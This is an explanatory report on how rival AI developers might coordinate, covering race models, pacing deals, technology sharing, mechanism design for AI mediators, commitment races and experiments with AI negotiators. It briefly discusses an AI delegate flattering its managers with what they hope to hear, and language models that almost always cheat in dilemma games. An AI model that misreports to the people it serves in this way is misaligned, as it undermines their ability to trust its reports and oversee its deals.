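- **Missiles.** In 1957 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.
- **Satellites.** The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States, which had given its own programme low priority, launched a satellite four months later.
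- **South African bombs.** South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were, and no race followed.

These cases show that the effects can occur, but the researchers chose them to fit the model. The missile case is also ambiguous. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by proving its claims, but it was not actually ahead, so it could hardly have proved that it was. An honest count would have calmed the Americans for a different reason, by showing that they were not behind.

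Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. Once governments became confident that a bomb was feasible, they hid their results and spent heavily. The AI race might become more decisive if recursive self-improvement turned a small lead into a large one. Information that was harmless earlier could then become dangerous.

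### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

In both models, developers choose their precautions once and cannot respond to a rival's actions, but a pacing agreement depends on such responses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

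Racing, but not lasting joint pacing, is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and the reverse holds when it is high. At intermediate levels either can happen, much as in the assurance game. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. The firms in this model care only about profit, so concern for the public would make pacing easier still.

This result assumes that each firm can see the other's capability immediately. In an extension, progress stays hidden until a firm deploys it, and the longer the delay, the harder it is to sustain pacing. Suppose two developers agree to work at half speed and one secretly works at full speed. If its rival finds out after six months, the cheating developer has gained a lead worth three months of full-speed work, compared with about two weeks if the rival finds out after one month. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, but only if rivals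 learned what the evaluators found.

However, faster detection does not always help. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a model in which a firm that moderately trusts its rival may stop without waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for proof. Each firm may then wait for the other, so neither stops early. If detection becomes faster still, a stop becomes self-enforcing and firms stop early again. An intermediary might prevent the mutual waiting by setting a date for both developers to stop and confirming soon afterwards that they have.

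### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Rivals can also share the technology itself. Stafford and Trager took the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear energy. In their model, a leader and a laggard accumulate ordinary AI discoveries until one side reaches a "transformative" breakthrough. Research by either can cause accidents that hurt both.

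Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good and the race begins. While the deal holds, the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting.

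Cash payments can fail where a deal to share technology works. A leader that pays its rival to stay out keeps moving further ahead, until the rival is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the money. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal.

Whether both sides accept the deal depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one numerical example, both accept when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. With a lead of three or more, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing. Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach, because the leader then has more to lose from a race.

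Stafford and Trager also found that a deal can sometimes hold without full monitoring. A laggard that could research in secret may still prefer to be given the leader's technology if the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do great damage. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over one piece of technology at fixed intervals.

The nuclear treaty gives the idea some support. Non-nuclear states objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and the final text, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968, guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could develop them. But scholars disagree on whether the treaty really traded technology for restraint, and some research has found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

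The deal also differs from mutual pacing in that the leader keeps working towards the breakthrough and the laggard concedes it. This would suit a leader that races because a rival is close behind, but it would do little for a developer that fears its own next model.

### Two proposals for opening up AI research

Internal model transparency, a 2026 proposal, would require a developer that uses a new model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies. The aim is to reduce the rewards of recursive self-improvement. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best scientific data. At present, Anthropic can use its coding model to overtake DeepMind in science. Under the rule, DeepMind could combine that coding model with its own better data. Anthropic would then gain less from automating AI research, so it would have less reason to hurry. Rivals could also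 test the model for dangers before its public release.

The proposal concedes that the rule would probably speed up overall progress at first, because it would let companies that had fallen behind back into the race. A slowdown is also harder to arrange among many companies than among few. Developers would still want better coding models because customers pay for them. A company could get around the rule by offering rivals a weakened version or charging an absurdly high price.

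The paper argues that compliance would be easy to check because inspectors would need to look only at access to the models, not at data centres or research notes. That is true of models a developer admits to using, but to find a secret model, someone would still have to look inside the company.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios, goes further in its governance plan *AI 2040*. The plan proposes "total research transparency", under which developers would immediately publish every algorithmic advance. The group hopes that everyone could then work on alignment with the same knowledge and that nobody would gain much by racing ahead. But inspectors would have to watch for any unreported idea, so the plan relies on a broad international agreement that also governs data centres and training.

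Both proposals narrow the gap between developers and make losing less painful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrower gap reduces the leader's precautions, while lower enmity (how much developers mind losing to a rival) increases them. A leader that is 0.4 ahead takes 40 per cent of full precautions when enmity is 1. If sharing halves the enmity, precautions rise to 80 per cent. If it also halves the gap, they fall back to 40 per cent. Sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

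*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technologies, gives another reason for caution. In the model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not deploy the technology unless it catches up. A sharing scheme that helps it catch up could cause a deployment that would not otherwise have happened.

### When a true warning looks like a trick

Developers may also want to tell each other about danger. Suppose developer A finds signs that the next generation of models will be hard to control. It warns developer B and proposes that both slow down. B knows that A would benefit if B slowed down, whether or not the danger was real.

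How much B should believe A's warning depends on how often B thinks A would raise a false alarm. Suppose B initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real, and is sure A would report a real one. If B thinks A would give the same warning half the time when there was no danger, the warning should raise B's estimate to only 33 per cent. If B thinks A would do so 10 per cent of the time, it should raise the estimate to 71 per cent.

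*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two developers, each with a private warning system. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past, so it can stay stuck after conditions change. Because the developers fear losing their place in the race, they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action.

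The second result is that developers undermine trust in all the shared evidence when they select what to disclose to make a warning look more severe. If A runs ten tests and sends B only the two most alarming results, B has reason to discount them even if both are accurate. The model implies that a warning is most credible when the recipient is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

An auditor could help by confirming that A had disclosed every test it ran, including the reassuring ones. B might still want to repeat the tests. Access to the internals of A's model would let it do so, but would also help B catch up. Giving B supervised access for only the disputed tests would be safer.

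Credibility does not solve the whole problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a "warning shot", an accident that falls short of a catastrophe. Everyone would believe in the danger after such an event, but in a winner-takes-all race the pressure to deploy first would remain. A developer that thought its own system safer than its rival's might even speed up. The accident would change the race only if it led to new liability rules or other measures that changed the payoffs. Still, the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic after the Hugging Face attack suggest that a warning shot can slow developers, at least briefly, without such measures.

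### What an intermediary should pass on

Compliance is the best-supported thing for an intermediary to report. Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden progress shows why developers need to learn about cheating quickly, and no penalty can work unless someone detects the breach. The main reservation is that moderately better monitoring can do harm in the waiting game. Stafford and Trager show that perfect monitoring is not always necessary.

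To show how credible a warning is, an intermediary should also report whether the evidence is complete and whether someone independent has repeated the tests. Han and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bostrom, likewise think openness about safety measures is plausibly beneficial, but warn that openness about source code and capabilities could intensify competition. The formal support is thin, however, because it comes mainly from one model of two developers.

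The case for withholding relative position is weaker, because the models differ on the effect of publishing it. Publishing it is dangerous when rivals are close, hostile and in a race that small leads decide, but it can calm them when they are far apart or luck matters more. Nobody has measured how hostile AI developers are to each other or how far small leads decide their race, so withholding position is a precaution for the case in which a mistake would be worst. It also fits the finding from mediation theory that a mediator can sometimes prevent conflict by keeping each side unsure of the other's strength.

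An intermediary could not combine the benefits of disclosure and secrecy by revealing positions only when the gap is wide. Developers who knew this rule would take its silence to mean that they were close, and would race harder. The intermediary would have to withhold positions in every case.

An intermediary cannot always verify that developers are complying with a deal without revealing who is ahead. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader slows down or waits, so both need to know the size of the gap. That kind of deal could not work if the intermediary hid the gap. A limit on the size of each developer's training runs would reveal less, because an auditor could report whether each developer had stayed within it without comparing the two. Whether the auditor could do so without leaking anything else is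 a technical question.

Developers also reveal a lot themselves. Each model release gives rivals a new estimate of where they stand, and OpenAI's decision to publish its progress on perplexity will give them another. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, such openness is safer when a small lead has little effect on who wins, and becomes more dangerous as small leads matter more.

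## How would AI-mediated bargaining between developers work?

A mediator that keeps each developer's position to itself can still use what it knows to look for a deal. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published in 2026, describes how AI systems might negotiate in this way. For two developers, A and B, the process would run as follows:

1. Each developer briefs an AI delegate, which negotiates for that developer alone. The delegate reads background documents and asks the managers about anything important they leave unclear, such as whether a later release would hurt more than a smaller training run.
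2. The delegate predicts how the talks are likely to go and chooses a strategy.
3. The two delegates deal with each other through a neutral mediator, which is also an AI system. Each side can tell it secrets that it does not pass on.
4. The mediator searches for deals that both sides would think well of and proposes them to the delegates.
5. Each delegate takes the proposal to its developer's managers and explains what stands in the way of better terms. The managers decide whether to accept.

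A delegate also consults the managers during the talks if it is unsure what they would want on an important question.

Forethought suggests training each delegate to get results that its developer likes, and training the mediator to find outcomes that are fair to everyone while giving the parties as little reason as possible to lie. A trusted third party could run the mediator. When the stakes are high, the parties could instead use a cryptographically secured system whose code they can all read.

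Security is one unsolved problem that Forethought names. Another is that developers do not know how to make a delegate reliably serve its principal's deeper interests instead of pleasing it in the short term. A delegate that aims to please might tell A's managers what they hope to hear, such as that B is about to give way. The managers' final approval is only a partial safeguard, since they would judge the proposal partly by the delegate's own analysis. Forethought suggests practising on small matters first, such as office temperature.

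### What developers could trade

The sketch covers negotiation in general. Rival AI developers could trade at least five things, and each may be a bigger sacrifice for one side than for the other.

| Term | Example of an offer | Who might find it costly |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause | No new large training run for six weeks | A developer whose chips would stand idle |
| Compute limit | No training run above an agreed size | A developer with less efficient methods |
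| Test threshold | Extra safeguards for any model that reaches a set score on a test of hacking skill | A developer whose models are close to that score |
| Release date | A finished model stays unreleased for a month | A developer that needs new revenue soon |
| Safety findings | Results of tests for dangerous behaviour | A developer whose tests would reveal its methods |

Developers can trade concessions when the same concession costs them different amounts. Suppose developers A and B have to share out eight weeks of release delays and a 20 per cent cut in training compute. The whole delay would cost A $50 million or B $10 million. The whole compute cut would cost A $10 million or B $50 million. If they split both evenly, each loses $30 million. If A takes the compute cut and B takes the delay, each loses only $10 million.

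Human negotiators find such trades too, but each side first has to reveal which item it cares less about, and the other side can exploit that information. A confidential mediator could propose the trade without telling either side what the other revealed.

### A rule that makes honesty pay

Developers could lie to the mediator about their costs in the hope of better terms. A simple rule removes this temptation when two developers are negotiating a joint pause, provided each cares only about the pause's length and likes it less the further it is from its ideal in either direction. Suppose A's ideal is 6 weeks and B's is 14. Each tells the mediator its ideal in confidence, and the mediator announces the shorter one, 6 weeks.

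A has no reason to lie because it gets exactly what it wants. B would like a longer pause but cannot get one. If B names any number above 6, the pause still lasts 6 weeks, and if it names a number below 6, the pause gets shorter. The same reasoning applies to any two ideal lengths, so neither developer has to guess what the other will say.

Announcing the average of the two reports would look fairer, but it would fail because each developer could gain by misreporting. Honest reports would produce a pause of 10 weeks. A could bring that down to 7 by naming 0, and B could bring it up to 14 by naming 22. If the mediator accepts any number from 0 to 26, A ends up naming 0 and B 26. The pause then lasts 13 weeks, and the mediator has learned almost nothing about what either developer wanted.

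Choosing the shorter ideal also gives both developers a reason to accept the result, since each prefers 6 weeks to no pause. This remains true with more developers, but the least willing one sets the length for all of them. With ideals of 2, 6, 9, 12 and 14 weeks, the pause lasts 2 weeks. The mediator could choose the middle number, 9, without giving any developer a reason to lie about its ideal. However, if each developer minds a week too many as much as a week too few, the one that wanted 2 weeks would prefer no pause to a 9-week one, and the mediator cannot make it stay.

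The announcement also reveals something about each developer's ideal pause. B knows that it said 14, so it can tell that A said 6, and it might guess that A plans to start a large training run in seven weeks. A learns only that B's ideal is at least 6. If A cares about hiding its plans as well as about the length of the pause, it may name a different number. The mediator could reveal less by letting developers choose only 5, 10 or 15 weeks. A would then choose 5, and B would learn only that A's ideal was less than about 7.5 weeks, but the pause would be one week shorter than A wanted.

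A mediator could reveal less by answering only "deal" or "no deal" to the terms each side submits. But a developer that could keep submitting new terms would soon find its rival's limit. Each well-chosen attempt halves the range of possible limits, so four attempts narrow a 16-week range to one week. The mediator would have to restrict the number of attempts.

### Why side payments bring back the incentive to lie

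Choosing the shorter pause doesn't account for how much the length matters to each developer. Suppose that extending the pause from 6 weeks to 14 would cost A $40 million and be worth $60 million to B. If B paid A $50 million for the longer pause, each would be $10 million better off. (Whether competition law would let one developer pay another to slow down is a separate question.) To find such a payment, the mediator has to ask how much the longer pause would cost A and how much it would be worth to B, and both developers now have a reason to lie.

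Suppose the mediator sets the payment halfway between A's stated cost and B's stated value, and cancels the deal if the stated cost is higher. Each developer knows its own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $100 million. A can get a higher payment by overstating its cost, and B can pay less by understating its value, but either can lose the deal by exaggerating too much. In the best solution of this game, A states two-thirds of its true cost plus $25 million, which is about $52 million. B states two-thirds of its true value plus about $8 million, which is about $48 million. Because A's stated cost is higher than B's stated value, the mediator cancels a deal that would have been worth $20 million.

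In this solution, the developers reach a deal only when the value to B exceeds the cost to A by at least $25 million. They miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so they still get 84 per cent of the total gains.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no cleverer rule can solve this problem completely. Their theorem applies to two sides that bargain over a trade when four conditions hold:

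- Each side's cost or value is private information and tells it nothing about the other's.
- The possible costs and values overlap, so that neither side can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists.
- Either side can walk away.
- No outsider adds money.

No procedure can then guarantee both honest reports and every worthwhile deal. A more intelligent mediator would not remove this limit. If a procedure leads A and B to shade their figures, a mediator could ask for the true figures, do the same shading for them and reach the same result. A proof that covers procedures that ask for the true figures therefore covers all the others too. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that in the example above, with every figure equally likely, no procedure achieves more than 84 per cent of the possible gains on average.

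The reason is that the mediator would run short of money. A developer has no motive to lie if its own report never changes the price it pays or receives. The mediator could arrange this by charging B A's cost of $40 million and paying A the $60 million that the deal is worth to B. Both would tell the truth and every worthwhile deal would go through, but the mediator would be $20 million short. Averaged over all possible costs and values, the shortfall would be about $17 million per negotiation.

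A government that wanted a slower race could pay this subsidy, but the developers could collude to cheat it. If A claimed a cost of zero and B claimed a value of $100 million, B would pay nothing and A would collect $100 million.

The theorem is less of an obstacle when both sides know a deal is worthwhile. If everyone knew that a longer pause would cost A at most $45 million and be worth at least $55 million to B, the mediator could set the payment at $50 million without asking any questions. The obstacle is greatest when developers disagree about whether a longer pause is worth having at all, as many do.

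Forethought accepts that impossibility theorems rule out a perfect mediator, but argues that designers can aim for a system in which lying rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps only in circumstances that a party would find hard to recognise. In the example, an imperfect procedure still delivers 84 per cent of the benefit, which supports part of this argument.

It is harder to keep the parties from recognising when a lie would help them. If the developers can inspect the mediator, a delegate can run thousands of practice negotiations against a copy of it and look for lies that work. Openness therefore makes the mediator easier to exploit as well as more trustworthy. A simple rule such as choosing the shorter pause does not have this weakness, because practice would reveal no useful lie. This is a reason to use simple published rules where they fit and reserve open-ended judgement for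 the parts of a deal that need it.

### When one side has the better negotiator

The terms depend on what each side knows about the other, as well as on the mediator's rule. Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, an essay on AI in commercial negotiation, considers what happens when software makes both sides' interests easier to see. The two sides could reach a quick and fair agreement, since an equal split is an obvious way to divide gains they can both see. He thinks large companies will prevent this because they have more data and can afford specialised tools, so they will know more about the other side than it knows about them. In the example of the longer pause, if B discovered that A's cost was $40 million, it could offer $41 million and keep $19 million of the $20 million gain.

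His main example is Walmart, which in 2022 began using a chatbot from the firm Pactum to renegotiate 89 of its more than 100,000 supplier contracts. The chatbot asked for discounts or later payment dates. In return, suppliers could get 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended a contract, which it could previously do at once. Suppliers could choose among these options but had no say in setting them. Walmart reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers that took part and saved an average of 1.5 per cent.

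The Walmart case is modest evidence for a large claim, because Walmart saved little and could dictate terms to small suppliers long before it had a chatbot. But Eidenmüller also argues that equal information would not make the parties equal, because the stronger side can improve its own alternative to a deal or worsen the other side's. A leading AI developer could do this by buying up scarce chips before the talks, so that its rival had more to fear from a race. A mediator that proposed only terms both sides preferred to racing would then propose terms that favoured the leader.

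The developer with the best model may also have the best delegate, which would help it get better terms and perhaps extend its lead. A shared mediator would limit this advantage if it used a fixed rule that made telling the truth the best strategy, because a more skilled delegate could then do no better than a less skilled one. But the delegates would still have to agree on the rule, and a skilled one could push for a rule that favored its developer.

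### Why capable AI systems might still fail to agree

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that AI systems could fail to reach a deal even if they were highly intelligent and faithfully served the people they represented. In the Cuban missile crisis, both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to it. Torges does not think a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would necessarily have avoided the danger.

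He gives two reasons. First, there are often several good deals, and the parties prefer different ones. Suppose A and B would both accept either a compute limit or a test threshold, but A does better under the limit and B under the threshold. If each holds out for its favourite, they get neither. Intelligence does not determine which of them should give way. Second, the parties may start with different beliefs about each other. If A means its threat to walk out and B thinks it is a bluff, the talks can collapse even though both are reasoning well.

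Torges expects separately developed systems to have more of these problems. A system learns to do well against the counterparts it is trained against, which may bargain quite differently from a rival's system. He compares this with research on the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers were usually 42 to 48 per cent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. People from different cultures also tend to cooperate less with each other than with their own group, though Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

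The AI systems could first try to agree on a standard of fairness, but each standard favours somebody, so they would have to bargain over that too. Torges concludes that people cannot safely leave the problem to the systems. He thinks human developers are better placed to solve it in advance, because they do not yet know which arrangement would favour them and can concentrate on avoiding disaster. This advantage is smaller for a pacing deal than for the distant conflicts he has in mind, because a developer that is short of chips already knows it would prefer a compute limit.

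Human approval also reduces the danger. Torges writes about very powerful systems that might start a war, whereas in Forethought's sketch the managers can see that talks are stuck and give their delegates new instructions. His objection becomes more serious if delegates can bind their developers without human approval, or if negotiations move faster than people can follow.

### Commitment races

Binding promises can also defeat a rule that otherwise works well. Suppose the mediator is about to announce the 6-week pause, and again assume that a week too many is as bad for each developer as a week too few. B could bind itself to refuse any pause shorter than 11 weeks. A would then give in and name 11, because 11 weeks is 5 weeks from its ideal and no pause is 6 weeks from it. But A could also bind itself to refuse any pause longer than 6 weeks. If both bind themselves before learning what the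 other has done, there is no pause, and both are worse off than under the original rule. Researchers call this rush to make the first binding demand a commitment race.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how AI systems could get into this position. Before two systems bargain, each may commit to a procedure for making demands, try to find out what the other has committed to, or wait and prepare. They then reveal their demands. If the demands are compatible, the systems divide the resource accordingly. If not, each does what it had planned to do without a deal.

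The danger comes partly from delay. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before discovering that their demands total 120 per cent. An AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the two clashed, but the other would then have reason to demand more. Each may therefore decide that an unconditional demand is safer.

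In this model, every commitment is fully believable and neither side has private information, so a mediator that only collected secrets would not help. The model covers only two agents and leaves out the choices of the people who build them. It shows how bargaining could break down but does not estimate how likely that is. Developers could reduce the risk by agreeing to bar their delegates from making binding demands before or during the talks, although each would have to check that the other had complied.

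### Making a failed negotiation less harmful

Delegates that cannot be sure of agreeing could still use safe Pareto improvements to make disagreement less harmful. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe one does so no matter how the delegates would have bargained, so the parties don't have to predict the outcome or agree on what would be fair.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a delegate, who can demand the desert or yield it. By default the delegates send armies, so there is a war if both demand the desert. The countries instead order their delegates to send no armies, but to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war.

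| What the delegates do | Original result | How the delegates score the new game | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 each | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands, one yields | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both yield | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The delegates face the same scores as before, so they should make the same choices. The only change is that a clash now gives each country 1 point instead of −3.

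The false score for a clash is essential. If the delegates knew that a clash was worth 1 point, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did, so both would demand it and get 1 point. A country whose delegate would otherwise have won the desert and 2 points would be worse off, so it might refuse to take part.

Developers could try something similar. Suppose A and B agree that if their delegates fail to settle on a compute limit, both may race at full speed but must keep running an agreed set of safety tests. The delegates would still bargain as if failure meant a race without tests. If the tests slowed both developers equally, neither would be at a greater competitive disadvantage than in a race without tests, and both would face a lower risk of an accident.

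A lottery could sometimes replace a conflict. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest one for two sides that would otherwise fight over territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each side, each would lose 20 by going to war, and A would win 60 per cent of the time. War is then worth 40 to A and 20 to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both gain 20. But the two sides have to agree on the odds, which becomes a new bargaining problem if A insists on a 60 per cent chance of winning and B insists on 50.

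Side payments make more improvements possible. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) starts with a game in which two players each dare or swerve. If both dare, each scores −9. If both swerve, each scores 3. If only one dares, that player scores 5 and the other scores 1. Player 2 can also concede, but never would, because player 1 would then score 8 and player 2 would score 0.

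The players agree to make symbolic moves first, then act and pay each other according to the result. If player 1 symbolically dares and player 2 symbolically swerves, player 2 actually concedes and player 1 pays it 3 points. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Other arrangements raise the score for a double dare from −9 to −2 and for a double swerve from 3 to 4. In computer experiments with randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable.

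All of this depends on demanding conditions. In the desert example, each country's instructions must be public, binding, and conditional on the other country giving matching ones. Otherwise one country could send an army against a delegate who had none. The delegates must also play the new game exactly as they would have played the old one, which Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a reasonable assumption but cannot guarantee.

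The parties must also want to join. DiGiovanni lists three things that could stop them:

- A rival that takes part may demand more because a clash has become less costly.
- A rival that stays out may bargain harder against those that take part.
- The parties may insist on different improvements, as in the dispute over the lottery.

The remedy for higher demands is to take part only if the rival demands what it would have demanded without the arrangement. This would be hard to check with real developers, because B would need to know what A's delegate would have demanded in a negotiation that never took place.

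*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, a 2024 paper, studies delegates that bargain as usual and propose a better outcome only if their demands conflict. Macé and colleagues explain that, under certain conditions, each party has its own reason to use such a delegate, and no party ends up worse off than under the efficient deal it likes least. The parties must commit independently and be able to verify each other's commitments. No party may expect that making a fallback proposal available will lead the others to bargain harder. The result also assumes that everyone knows how much each outcome is worth to everyone else, whereas developers normally have private information about this. Macé and colleagues believe they could easily extend the result to cover private information.

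A mediator could meet the first of these conditions by collecting both delegates' instructions before revealing either. Verification is harder. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores safe improvements based on commitments that the parties can check only afterwards, which may suit developers better than proof in advance. But by the time B discovers that A has skipped the agreed safety tests, A may already have benefited.

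DiGiovanni warns that an early, careless commitment could make a safe improvement impossible later. Before their delegates make any demands, developers would therefore do best to settle what happens if negotiation fails. By Torges' reasoning, this would also be easiest then, while neither side knows whom the arrangement will favour.

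## What have experiments with AI negotiators and mediators found?

No known experiment has put an AI mediator between rival AI developers. Researchers have tested AI mediators and delegates on a shopping dispute, a quarrel between roommates, simple games and simulated purchases. The results show how well AI systems handle parts of the job, such as spotting a trade or keeping a secret.

### AI and human mediators in a shopping dispute

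*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI mediators with human ones in a role-play about a basketball jersey. The buyer ordered it online for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived, while the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they argue about a refund, the reviews and apologies.

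All 164 sellers were people in the United States who took part online, and the language model GPT-4o played every buyer. The human mediators were also online participants, not professionals, and they read the same instructions as the AI mediator. The AI mediator used two versions of GPT-5. After each message, a small version rated how much the dispute needed help, and the full version wrote to the parties whenever the rating was above seven out of ten.

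Before the dispute, sellers divided 100 points among the issues by how much each mattered to them. The buyer always put 57 points on a refund and 14 on keeping its review online. The average seller put 39 on refusing a refund and 30 on getting that review removed. If the seller refuses any refund and the buyer keeps the review up, the seller scores 39 on these two issues and the buyer 14. Both do better with a trade in which the seller refunds half the price and the buyer removes the review. The seller then scores about 50 and the buyer 28.5.

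| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Messages after which the mediator suggested a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| Person | 50 | 58% | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54% | – |

The AI mediator suggested trades far more often than the human mediators did, a difference much too large to be chance. The evidence that its suggestions led to better deals is weaker. Hale and Gratch tested whether the AI mediator's advantage in joint gains (the two sides' points added together) grew as the room for trades increased. It did, but the *p*-value was 0.056, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong 5.6 per cent of the time, just above the usual limit of 5 per cent.

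The same test on the sellers' points alone gave a *p*-value of 0.04, and the test on the buyer's gave 0.16. With three tests, a common correction for multiple testing would require a *p*-value below 0.017, and none was that low. The tests also compared the AI mediator only with human mediators, so they don't show that it produced better deals than no mediator.

The difference in failed talks could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.53). A study would need about 340 disputes with each kind of mediator, rather than the roughly 50 used here, to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 47 and 58 per cent.

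Hale and Gratch found clearer evidence that the AI mediator calmed people. On a scale from 0 to 1, sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 before its messages to 0.18 after them, while human mediators made no significant difference. However, another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched people's ratings moderately well for anger and hardly at all for fear.

Both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities, which is an important limit on applying the result to bargaining between AI developers. The AI mediator did not have to get this information from people who might lie, the hardest part of the task in bargaining theory.

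### Learning what a party wants

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tested a mediator that had to find out a party's priorities for itself. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked for 8 to 10 minutes with a mediator built on GPT-4o, and 18 talked with a professional human mediator.

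Trust in the mediator rose by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups. The AI system estimated what the students wanted more accurately than the professionals did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. But the students had no reason to mislead either mediator, because they never went on to negotiate. A developer would have a reason if it expected the mediator to use its answers to set the terms.

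### Finding words that many people can accept

Earlier work looked for common ground among larger groups. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. According to Bergen and Kraus, language models drafted group statements for people discussing social or political issues, and a model that predicted each person's preferences ranked them. The system did not have to deal with cheating, because endorsing a statement does not commit a group to any sacrifice.

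Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, simulated a process in which groups merge step by step until one contains a majority. Each agent began with a sentence about how to deal with global warming. A mediator repeatedly picked two groups and proposed a new sentence on which they could merge. Software turned every sentence into a list of 512 numbers, and the distance between two lists represented disagreement. In the simplest version, an agent accepted a proposal if it was closer to the agent's own sentence than the status quo was.

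Briman and colleagues tested a mediator that proposed compromises between two groups of agents. When GPT-3.5 wrote ten possible sentences and the mediator chose the one closest to the groups' weighted average, the agents reached a majority after about five rounds. It took 7.5 rounds when the mediator had only one sentence to propose, and about 42 with random sentences. Three wordings of the instructions for writing ten sentences produced similar results, and the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which was fastest.

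The simulation supports the idea that a mediator gains by comparing many possible deals. But the simulated mediator knew exactly what every agent wanted, and the effect of lying was left for future research. Runs also ended once a majority was reached, which may not be enough for pacing if one of the leading developers stays out. Some runs had still not produced a majority after 10,000 rounds, but only when agents never accepted anything worse than the status quo and a group's members could move only if enough of them approved.

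### Cooperation when each side gains by cheating

A party can accept a compromise and then break it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what makes language models cooperate in games where a player can gain by cheating. They used the prisoner's dilemma and three related games: three players contributing to a common pot, an investor trusting a partner who can keep the returns, and two sellers who each gain by slightly undercutting the other. They told each model to maximise its own points.

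The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. All except GPT-4o almost always cheated in the unmodified games. The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's record. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners.
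- **Acting mediator.** Each player proposes a rule by which a mediator would move for those who delegate to it. The players vote on the proposals, then decide whether to delegate to the winner.
- **Contract.** Each player proposes payments that depend on what the players do. They vote, and the winning contract takes effect if everyone accepts it.

The table shows average scores on a scale where 0 per cent means everyone cheats and 100 per cent means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

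| Mechanism | Equal mix of all six models | After users switch to better models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | – |
| Reputation, simple record | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
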